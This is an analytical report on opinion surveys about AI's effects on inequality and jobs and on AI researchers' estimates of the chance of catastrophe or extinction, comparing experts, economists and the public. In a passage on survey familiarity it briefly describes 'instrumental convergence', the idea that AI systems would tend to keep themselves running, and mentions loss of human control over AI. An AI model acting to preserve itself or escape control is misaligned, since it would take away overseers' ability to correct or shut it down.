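Most of the public (65%) thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Only 7% thought society would share the benefits fairly, 6% thought they would go mainly to workers whose productivity improves, and 22% didn't know. About half (51%) agreed that AI would lead to "more income inequality and a more polarised society", and 21% disagreed, though some of those who agreed may have had only polarisation in mind. American figures are similar. In January 2026, 55% of Americans agreed with the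 same statement in an Ipsos poll of 1,085 adults, and in October 54% saw a high risk of greater inequality in the Ipsos poll for ABC News.

The table compares the four groups. Figures in brackets leave out people who answered "don't know".

| Expectation | Public | Aged 16–29 | Students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies | 65% (83%) | 55% (71%) | 57% (64%) | 58% (62%) |
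| More income inequality and a more polarised society | 51% (71%) | 54% (66%) | 59% (66%) | 60% (66%) |
| Far more jobs lost than created, with widespread unemployment | 57% (77%) | 56% (72%) | 55% (63%) | 37% (43%) |
| Jobs lost so fast that civil unrest follows | 22% (32%) | 28% (35%) | 34% (37%) | 10% (11%) |

King's College London finds a "broad consensus" on who will benefit, but the undecided hide a real difference. Only 7% of employers had no opinion, compared with 22% of the public. Among those who had one, the public was far more likely to expect the benefits to go to investors and large companies, by 83% to 62%. On inequality, by contrast, employers look the most worried of the four groups only because so few of them were undecided. Without the "don't knows" they come out slightly below the public, and the difference is small enough to be chance. (Leaving out the undecided assumes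 that they would have split like everyone else, which may not be true.)

Employers and the public disagree mainly about jobs. Among employers, 49% thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminated, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 60% of employers expected more inequality and 37% expected widespread unemployment, so at least 23% expected more inequality without widespread unemployment.

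Employers may be more hopeful about jobs because they see how firms use AI, or because they stand to gain from it. They don't seem reluctant to cut staff. If AI meant they needed fewer people, 50% would see redundancies as a straightforward business decision or a positive step. Among the 396 employers who reported productivity gains from AI, 41% had put the gains into more AI or other technology, 14% had raised pay or bonuses, and 11% had returned value to shareholders or owners. Few firms had passed the gains directly to workers or owners, but reinvestment should make a firm more valuable, which benefits its owners.

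Far fewer people expect civil unrest than widespread unemployment. At least 35% of the public expected widespread unemployment but did not say that it would cause unrest. Among students, 34% expected unrest, compared with 22% of the public, but most of that gap also disappears when undecided respondents are excluded. Employers are still much less likely than the other groups to expect unrest. The question covered only unrest from rapid job losses, so the results don't capture expectations of unrest over inequality among people who still have jobs.

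Britons are more likely to see junior professionals than low-paid service workers as most at risk from AI. When Opinium asked which workers AI put most at risk, 38% named junior and entry-level professionals, 28% named middle managers and experienced professionals, 22% named people in routine manual jobs, and only 10% named low-paid service workers such as cleaners and carers. If they are right, AI could widen the gap between generations while narrowing the gap between office and manual workers. When asked about today's young people, 34% expected AI to leave them less financially secure than their parents' generation, and 14% expected it to leave them more secure.

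### My job and everyone else's

People usually expect AI to do more harm to society than to themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative than positive* (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey that asked about both. Surveys of workers find wider gaps between the two.

| Survey (2026) | Society or the economy | Oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February, US adults | 40% expect a negative impact on society | 31% expect a negative impact on them personally |
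| King's College London, April, UK workers | 69% worry about the economic impact of job losses | 38% worry about AI replacing their own job |
| Ipsos for Groundwork, June, US workers | 67% expect AI to make the worker experience worse | 30% expect AI to replace or worsen their own job |

Most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but few workers expect it to replace their own, and these beliefs can both be right. Only 6% of employed people told Ipsos that AI would replace their job. *What workers are saying about AI* (Young and Mendez) contrasts this figure with the general gloom about jobs. But if AI did replace 6% of jobs and no new ones appeared, there would still be fewer jobs. Workers who expect to keep their jobs while others lose theirs are also predicting inequality, and they expect to be among the better off.

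Differences in the answer options account for some of the gap. Ipsos asked workers to choose whether AI would improve or worsen the worker experience across the economy, but its question about their own job also let them answer that AI would have no effect, and 34% of employed people did. Counting only those who chose a direction, 69% were negative about the economy and 47% about their own job, which narrows the gap from 37 points to 22. Pew offered the same options for both of its questions and found a gap of only nine points in negative answers. Its respondents were also more often positive about AI's impact on themselves (23%) than on society (16%).

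Experience probably explains part of the rest. People know their own work firsthand but learn about everyone else's from the news. A story about layoffs can make readers worry about the economy without changing what they see at work. In an Ipsos poll, 36% of American workers said AI was having a positive impact on the type of work they do, and 28% said a negative one. Young and Mendez note that workers who use AI on the job were even more positive.

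People may also judge themselves too favourably. King's College London tested this on a different subject by randomly splitting its public sample in two. It asked one half whether AI tools were making people's ability to think for themselves better or worse, and the other half about their own ability. Some 60% said AI was making people worse at thinking, but only 27% said so of themselves. Excluding the 18% of the second half who said they didn't use AI tools raises the 27% only to 33%. Because the split was random, the remaining gap almost certainly comes from asking people about themselves rather than others. The same tendency could lead workers to think they are harder to replace than their colleagues.

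YouGov's respondents seemed less worried about their families' jobs than about the job market, and YouGov suggests one reason is that some of them have no job to lose. Its poll around the start of June found the same contrast beyond jobs, with more Americans expecting AI to harm the economy than to help it, but an even split over its effect on their own lives (YouGov, 2026).

People report much more personal worry about AI when a question includes their family. In YouGov's May poll, 51% were very or somewhat worried about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026) reports a similar 53% in a June Ipsos poll. A household often has more than one job to lose, and people may find it easier to imagine a son or daughter out of work than themselves. In Britain, 50% of parents with children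 under 30 were worried about AI's effect on their child's career, and 15% were excited.

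## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is, and how many put it first?

In 2023, the typical AI researcher put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at about 5%. In 2024, when a different team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Both figures can be right, because a researcher can think a catastrophe is possible and still worry more about something else.

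### The 5% estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) in 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in October 2025. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in late 2025.

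Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist, then divide 100% probability among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Each respondent also got one question chosen at random from three that were more direct.

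| Question (2023) | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

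The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. On the first question, one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. Still, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so an answer of 5% doesn't show that a respondent is pessimistic overall.

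Wording affects researchers as well as the public. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the third question describes a narrower event than the second and should get lower answers. It got higher ones. Given the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report (23 and 26 points), the margin of error on the difference between the two means is

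$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{23^2}{1321}+\frac{26^2}{661}}\approx2.3$$

points. The actual difference is 3.2 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. As with YouGov's respondents and nuclear war, naming a cause seems to make a disaster feel more likely. The first question had the opposite effect. Assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist should raise the estimate if anything, but the mean was only 9%. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably led people to leave less for the worst one.

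Researchers' median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Because people favour round numbers, the median can stay the same even when opinions change, and the share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. But the mean answers to the direct questions hardly changed over the same period, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on AI advances and from 20.5% to 19.4% on loss of control. It is therefore doubtful that researchers became less worried.

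Some other surveys have produced lower figures. In a 2019 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, 524 authors from two of the same conferences gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That question did not specify a probability, so "plausibly" could mean anything from 1% upwards.

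### What forecasters say

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament from June to October 2022 that brought experts on several kinds of risk together with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *The Extinction Tournament* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

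For extinction caused by AI alone, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts' figure is fairly close to AI Impacts' 5%, particularly as the tournament left out disempowerment. It is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.49% to 10%, because the tournament had only 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biology combined. Participants debated each other and could win money for accuracy, but the two groups did not converge.

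Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but they greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress, which weakens the case for preferring their lower number. They gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, and AI won one that year. Someone who expects slow progress will also expect fewer chances for a disaster before 2100.

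However, correcting the timetable might not change the estimate of danger much. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' respondents moved their forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. Researchers may think the danger depends more on what people do with powerful AI than on when it arrives.

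Experts give much higher estimates when the definition of a catastrophe is broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. If the world carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical safeguards in place, five risks were still above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. These estimates are of limited use for judging the risk of extinction, because a catastrophe in this study could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a large cyberattack could cause that loss without killing anyone.

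The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe. Having both estimates makes it possible to distinguish fear of AI from general pessimism.

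LEAP can track how individuals change their minds, an advantage noted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each round. LEAP's members first returned to an old question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers their forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. LEAP has also had trouble with wording. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report because of an error over a question that involved predicting other people's judgements.

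### What researchers name first

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) surveyed people who had posted AI-related papers on arXiv since 2020. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyses 4,260 responses collected between June 20 and July 22, 2024, from people working in 92 countries, more than three-quarters of them at universities or research organisations. Respondents were positive overall, and 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But a large majority worried that some people would gain or suffer more than others.

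One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth at 3.4%, or about 126 answers, behind complaints about hype (5.1%).

That low result depends partly on where the team drew the boundaries between codes, because at least four other codes contain worries that could be about the same danger.

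| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

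The five shares add up to

$$4.0+3.4+2.0+1.6+1.0=12.0,$$

so at most 12.0% of answers carried any of these codes. The real share is probably a little lower, since an answer about a superintelligent system killing everyone could count under two or three of them. All the shares in the team's full table add up to about 137%, which means that the average answer carried roughly 1.4 codes.

Even 12% would overstate worry about extinction. One answer under "advanced AI" merely called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the most interesting one". AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. An answer under "alignment and control" was about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it served our interests, a concern that could apply to AI used in a bank or a hospital. The share of researchers whose main worry is an AI system causing a disaster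 for humanity is therefore probably between 3% and 12%.

Combining codes can also change the ranking. The five codes together would rank above malicious use, but critics of the extinction debate could combine codes as well. O'Donovan and colleagues put nearly a quarter of all answers in a cluster about how people use AI, covering malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Some of those answers may involve catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered virus. Karanam, the main coder, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse gave specific examples, and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The article adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

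### How 5% and 3% fit together

A group of 100 researchers could all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, while only three name extinction as their greatest worry. The other 97 might name something they consider more likely or more immediate, such as fraud, misinformation or job losses. The median probability would be 5%, and the share who put extinction first would be 3%.

The two results are therefore compatible, but the 97 still need explaining. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than most other harms on the list could cause. If people ranked their worries by expected harm and fully believed their own 5%, many more should have named extinction. Perhaps some had disempowerment in mind, or thought the danger was decades away. Others may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", without thinking through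 what it implied.

AI Impacts' data suggest that researchers can see a real chance of catastrophe and still think several other problems deserve more concern. Its respondents typically gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% to 10% chance. In 2023, 1,345 of them also rated how much concern eleven possible AI developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information came top, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the eleven by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh.

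Catastrophic misuse ranked much higher in that list. About 73% of researchers thought AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Like the American public, researchers seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI causing harm on its own.

### Who answered

The two surveys sampled different groups. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six prestigious venues, while UCL's list also included engineers who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Both surveys had low response rates, but the published rates aren't directly comparable. UCL reports 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. AI Impacts reports 15%, which counts people who answered at least one question as a share of working email addresses. The table calculates both rates as a share of all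 the addresses on each list.

| Stage | AI Impacts, October 2023 | UCL, June–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts did more than UCL to persuade people to respond. It offered $50 and sent several reminders, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on risk had no special reason to take part. UCL paid nothing and sent two reminders. It also dropped a fifth of the completed surveys, apparently because those respondents had not ticked "yes" on the consent form.

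Even so, more than eight in ten of the people AI Impacts invited didn't answer, and it wouldn't take a very large bias to change its headline. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance and 42% gave less. The true median would fall below 5% if researchers in the second group were about 28% less likely to respond than those in the first, because

$$1-\frac{42}{58}\approx0.28.$$

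Differences of that size do occur, since women responded at only about two-thirds of the average rate.

In the FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives a good reason to doubt that worried researchers caused such a bias. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had no obvious cause to promote, and they also gave a median of 5% on the direct questions. Only about 10% of all respondents described the subject as a particular interest. People who took their first degree in Asia gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment but were less likely than average to respond, which would tend to bias the results in the other direction.

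The London result would hold even if the bias were much larger. For the true share naming existential risk to be 10%, researchers with that worry would have to be less than a third as likely to respond as everyone else. That seems far-fetched, although O'Donovan and colleagues accept that some self-selection is likely. The finding that few researchers put extinction first is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 5%.

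Self-selected groups can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University answered a version of AI Impacts' question before a talk on existential risk from AI. Their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. People who attend an event about existential risk aren't typical, and the audience also saw slightly different wording, chose from ranges instead of filling in a blank box, and had two more years of AI progress to consider.

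Public statements by individual researchers are an even more selective sample. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three estimates cover different periods and conditions, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. They show that some people with inside knowledge of leading AI companies are far more worried than the median researcher was in 2023. Neither large survey can measure how far their colleagues have moved in the same direction since.

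### Is it worth asking for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to AI Impacts' whole approach. They argue that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had special access to the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They think the results reveal very little about diversity or uncertainty among researchers. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

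The charge about diversity is overstated. AI Impacts published the full spread of answers, and disagreement is among its clearest findings. 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and the middle half of answers on extinction or disempowerment spanned 19 percentage points. The survey also asked about ten concerns other than a catastrophe from wrongly set goals. The results of an open-ended question, meanwhile, don't distinguish someone whose second-greatest worry is extinction from someone who considers it absurd.

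The doubts about forecasting have more force. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do all *tasks* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. For all *occupations*, the date was 2116, about 70 years later, even though the two events are nearly the same. Respondents who are this inconsistent about dates are unlikely to have precise views on extinction.

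In the FAQ, Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates, but argues that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Grace adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to regulate a technology or speed it up depends on some view of its dangers. Both points are sound, but they show only that many researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, and don't justify using 5% in a calculation as if it were a measured probability.

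Another objection is that respondents who answered "5%" may have meant a far smaller chance. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates put existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they had to answer in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1%, and that respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These points make a simple slip unlikely, but they don't rule out that many respondents had no number in mind until someone asked for one.

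AI Impacts also acknowledges that its direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that some respondents wrote in other disasters when they had the chance. Extinction could account for only a small part of the 5%. Headlines tend to miss this, and "a 5% chance of human extinction" is a misleading summary of the survey.

### Does knowing the arguments go with concern?

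*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 graduate students, academics and engineers to find out why they disagree so much about existential risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent if they think the danger is real but exaggerated.

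Some 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic term in AI safety, or had only heard the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The more familiar respondents were with the idea, the less they tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers ($0.23^2\approx0.05$).

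The gap was larger on whether people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly. Only 15% of respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It is at least as plausible that being worried leads people to read about AI safety. The sample may also have produced part of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Most of the safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship programme that also funded the study, and they both knew the terms and took the risks seriously. There were about ten of them at most, but the survey was small enough for that to affect the correlation. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded.

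Field's study also included an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the texts were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people were left by that stage and the reading took under five minutes. Still, it doesn't support the idea that sceptics would quickly change their minds if someone explained the arguments to them.

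Researchers' expectations about how far AI will go may matter more than vocabulary. In the London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. This makes sense, because someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist has little reason to fear it and good reason to be annoyed by the publicity. But the great majority of those who thought AGI inevitable did not name existential risk or alignment, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that this group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

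## Do experts expect AI to widen inequality, and where do they part from the public?

Experts generally expect inequality to grow as AI spreads. Economists and members of the American public gave almost the same numerical forecasts of inequality. Experts and the public disagree much more about jobs and about whether AI will benefit people.

### What AI researchers worry about

A large majority of the AI researchers in University College London's 2024 survey worried that AI's harms and benefits would fall unequally. But almost every technology helps some people more than others, so a researcher could share this worry and still expect AI to leave the gap between rich and poor unchanged.

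Few researchers name inequality as their greatest worry about AI. When O’Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their one greatest worry, 3.8% of answers concerned inequality and 3.9% the control of AI by a few dominant actors. Another 3.2% were about companies developing AI for profit instead of the public good, and 2.1% criticised big technology firms. As with existential risk, the total depends on which codes are grouped together. These four add up to 13.0%, or a little less if some answers carried more than one code, which is close to the 12.0% for the five codes related to extinction and loss of control. Researchers were therefore about as likely to put the distribution of money and power first as to put a catastrophe first, and most named neither.

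### What economists forecast

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected numerical forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their main measure of inequality was the share of American wealth held by the richest 10% of households, which was 71.2% in 2023, up from a low of 62.7% in 1985.

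Participants also forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in early 2025. For each measure, they gave one forecast based on everything they expected to happen and three that assumed slow, moderate or "rapid" AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median forecast for 2050 | Richest 10%'s share of wealth | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
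|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 75% | 80% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 75% | 80% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 74.5% | 75% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 75% | 80% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The extra five points under rapid progress are a better guide to AI's effect than the rise to 75%, because wealth has been growing more concentrated since the 1980s and might continue to do so without AI. A share of 80% would be the highest since the late 1930s.

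Economists also forecast the labour share, the part of economic output that goes to workers and not to owners. It was 55.5% in 2025. For 2050 they expected 52% if AI progress is slow and 45% if it is rapid, so faster AI accounts for

$$\frac{52-45}{55.5-45}\approx0.67,$$

or two-thirds, of the fall they expect in the rapid case. The AI experts expected a still lower share of 40%.

Even so, economists expect the median household to become richer. They forecast that its income, after inflation, would rise from about $80,600 in 2023 to $93,200 in 2050, or to $100,000 if AI progress is rapid. Rapid progress would therefore add only about 7% to the median household's income in 2050, while Karger and colleagues calculate from the economists' growth forecasts that it would add 25% to the size of the economy.

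The close match between economists and the public is less impressive than it looks because all participants saw historical data before they answered. Someone who has just seen a line stay near 71% may well choose 75%. Karger and colleagues accept that the data could have pulled forecasts towards the past. The economists were also a small and unusual group. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and the economists who did were more junior and more often European than those invited. However, weighting for experience and region made little difference to the results.

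### More certain about pay than about unemployment

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls prominent American economists. In May 2026 it asked them whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. With answers weighted by each economist's confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

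They were more willing to take a position on pay. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and 13% disagreed. Lower pay for lawyers and programmers could bring their incomes closer to everyone else's, so those who agreed weren't necessarily predicting greater inequality. Hilary Hoynes, an economist at Berkeley, was more confident that inequality would rise, through falling wages at the lower end, than that unemployment would.

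In 2023 the Clark Center asked whether AI was likely to cause a measurable increase in income inequality. Two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who study automation disagreed, mainly over whether AI will help people without degrees do better-paid work or replace them in the work they already do. David Autor thought AI slightly more likely to reduce inequality than increase it, and hoped that a four-year degree would matter less for getting a well-paid job. Daron Acemoglu accepted that AI could become a useful tool for workers without degrees, but saw no sign of companies developing it that way, and expected most of the workers it displaces to be less educated and lower paid.

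By April 2026 Acemoglu, who had since won a Nobel prize, was predicting that AI would "increase inequality between labour and capital", and called this almost certain. This is one economist's judgement, reported in the Financial Times article *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens* alongside a poll of workers. For the poll, the research company Focaldata interviewed 2,365 people in Britain and 1,754 in the United States between February 26 and March 9. More than 60% of the best-paid workers used AI every day, compared with 16% of lower earners.

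Those figures compare workers with each other, not with owners, so they don't test Acemoglu's claim. They are better evidence about pay gaps between workers. If AI makes people more productive, and mostly well-paid people use it, those gaps could widen. Focaldata (2026) warns of a "two-tier economy" for this reason, although fewer than one in five workers overall used AI daily.

AI use differed mainly between occupations. Junior and senior lawyers used AI at similar rates, but both used it far more than people in lower-paid jobs in the same industry. This helps to reconcile the poll with experiments in which AI narrowed differences between colleagues. As the Financial Times' *Will AI widen inequality between workers?* explains, AI could narrow the gaps among call-centre workers and among management consultants while widening the gap between the two professions. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic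 historian at Oxford, told the newspaper that personal computers had spread in the same uneven way before the gap closed, but that a gap lasting a decade or two would be more worrying.

An older comparison found experts much more worried about inequality than the public was. In early 2024, Elon University's research centre Imagining the Digital Future reported that 70% of the technology experts it consulted expected AI's effect on wealth inequality by 2040 to be more negative than positive, against 37% of American adults. Fewer experts than members of the public expected a mostly negative effect on employment opportunities (43% against 55%). The centre describes its canvass of experts as non-scientific, so the gap on inequality may largely reflect who replied. Public opinion has also become more negative since then. Still, the experts who replied were more likely to worry about wealth inequality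 than about employment.

### Where experts and the public part

The best comparison on jobs comes from two 2024 Pew Research Center surveys that shared many questions. One covered 5,410 American adults in August, and the other covered 1,013 AI experts from August to October. Pew defined experts as people living in the United States who had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024 and said their work related to AI. The table draws on Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review that reprints some of Pew's results.

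| Answer (2024) | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 24% | 76% |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| Positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
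| Extremely or very concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Positive effect on elections | 9% | 11% |

The experts were less optimistic about the number of jobs than about how people will do them. While 73% expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, only 19% expected it to create more jobs than it removes, and 39% expected it to lead to fewer jobs. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 12% expected AI both to improve work and to reduce the number of jobs ($73+39-100=12$).

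The public was also more often undecided than experts, but this explains little of the gap between them. A third of adults didn't know whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. Among people who gave a definite answer, 36% of the public and 84% of experts expected to benefit, a gap of 48 points, compared with 52 when undecided people are included. By June 2026 the share of the public expecting fewer jobs had risen to 71%, so the gap on that question has probably grown unless experts also became more pessimistic.

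The two groups agreed on bias, false information and elections, and neither had much faith in AI companies. Both were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The London survey found similar common ground. Researchers and the British public picked the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Their views of the benefits were far apart, since 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives and fewer than 1% of researchers did. (The researchers worked in many countries, and the public answered a separate British survey in 2023.)

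A study by Luye Bao and colleagues, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, shows the same pattern. It surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public, and statistically grouped people who gave similar combinations of answers about risks and benefits.

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
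| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If "positive" means high benefits and low risks, and "sceptical" means the reverse, then 61.5% of scientists saw high benefits, compared with 25.6% of the public, while similar shares of scientists (50.4%) and the public (46.5%) saw high risks. Scientists seem to differ from the public mainly in their view of AI's benefits rather than its risks, with the big exception of job loss.

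### Sex, pay and self-interest

Most AI experts are men, and men are keener on AI. In Pew's expert survey, 81% of men and 64% of women expected AI to benefit them. If half the experts had been women, the total would have been about

$$\frac{81+64}{2}=72.5$$

per cent instead of 76%, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 52 points to about 48. On excitement about AI, the same adjustment reduces a gap of 36 points to about 30. Concern about job loss was similar among male and female experts, so the make-up of the sample can't explain the gap there at all.

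Pay could matter more. AI experts tend to earn well, and the Focaldata poll shows that well-paid workers are the ones already using AI, so experts may expect to benefit because they already do. A fair test would compare experts with equally well-paid graduates in other fields. The published comparison is with all adults, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of being well off.

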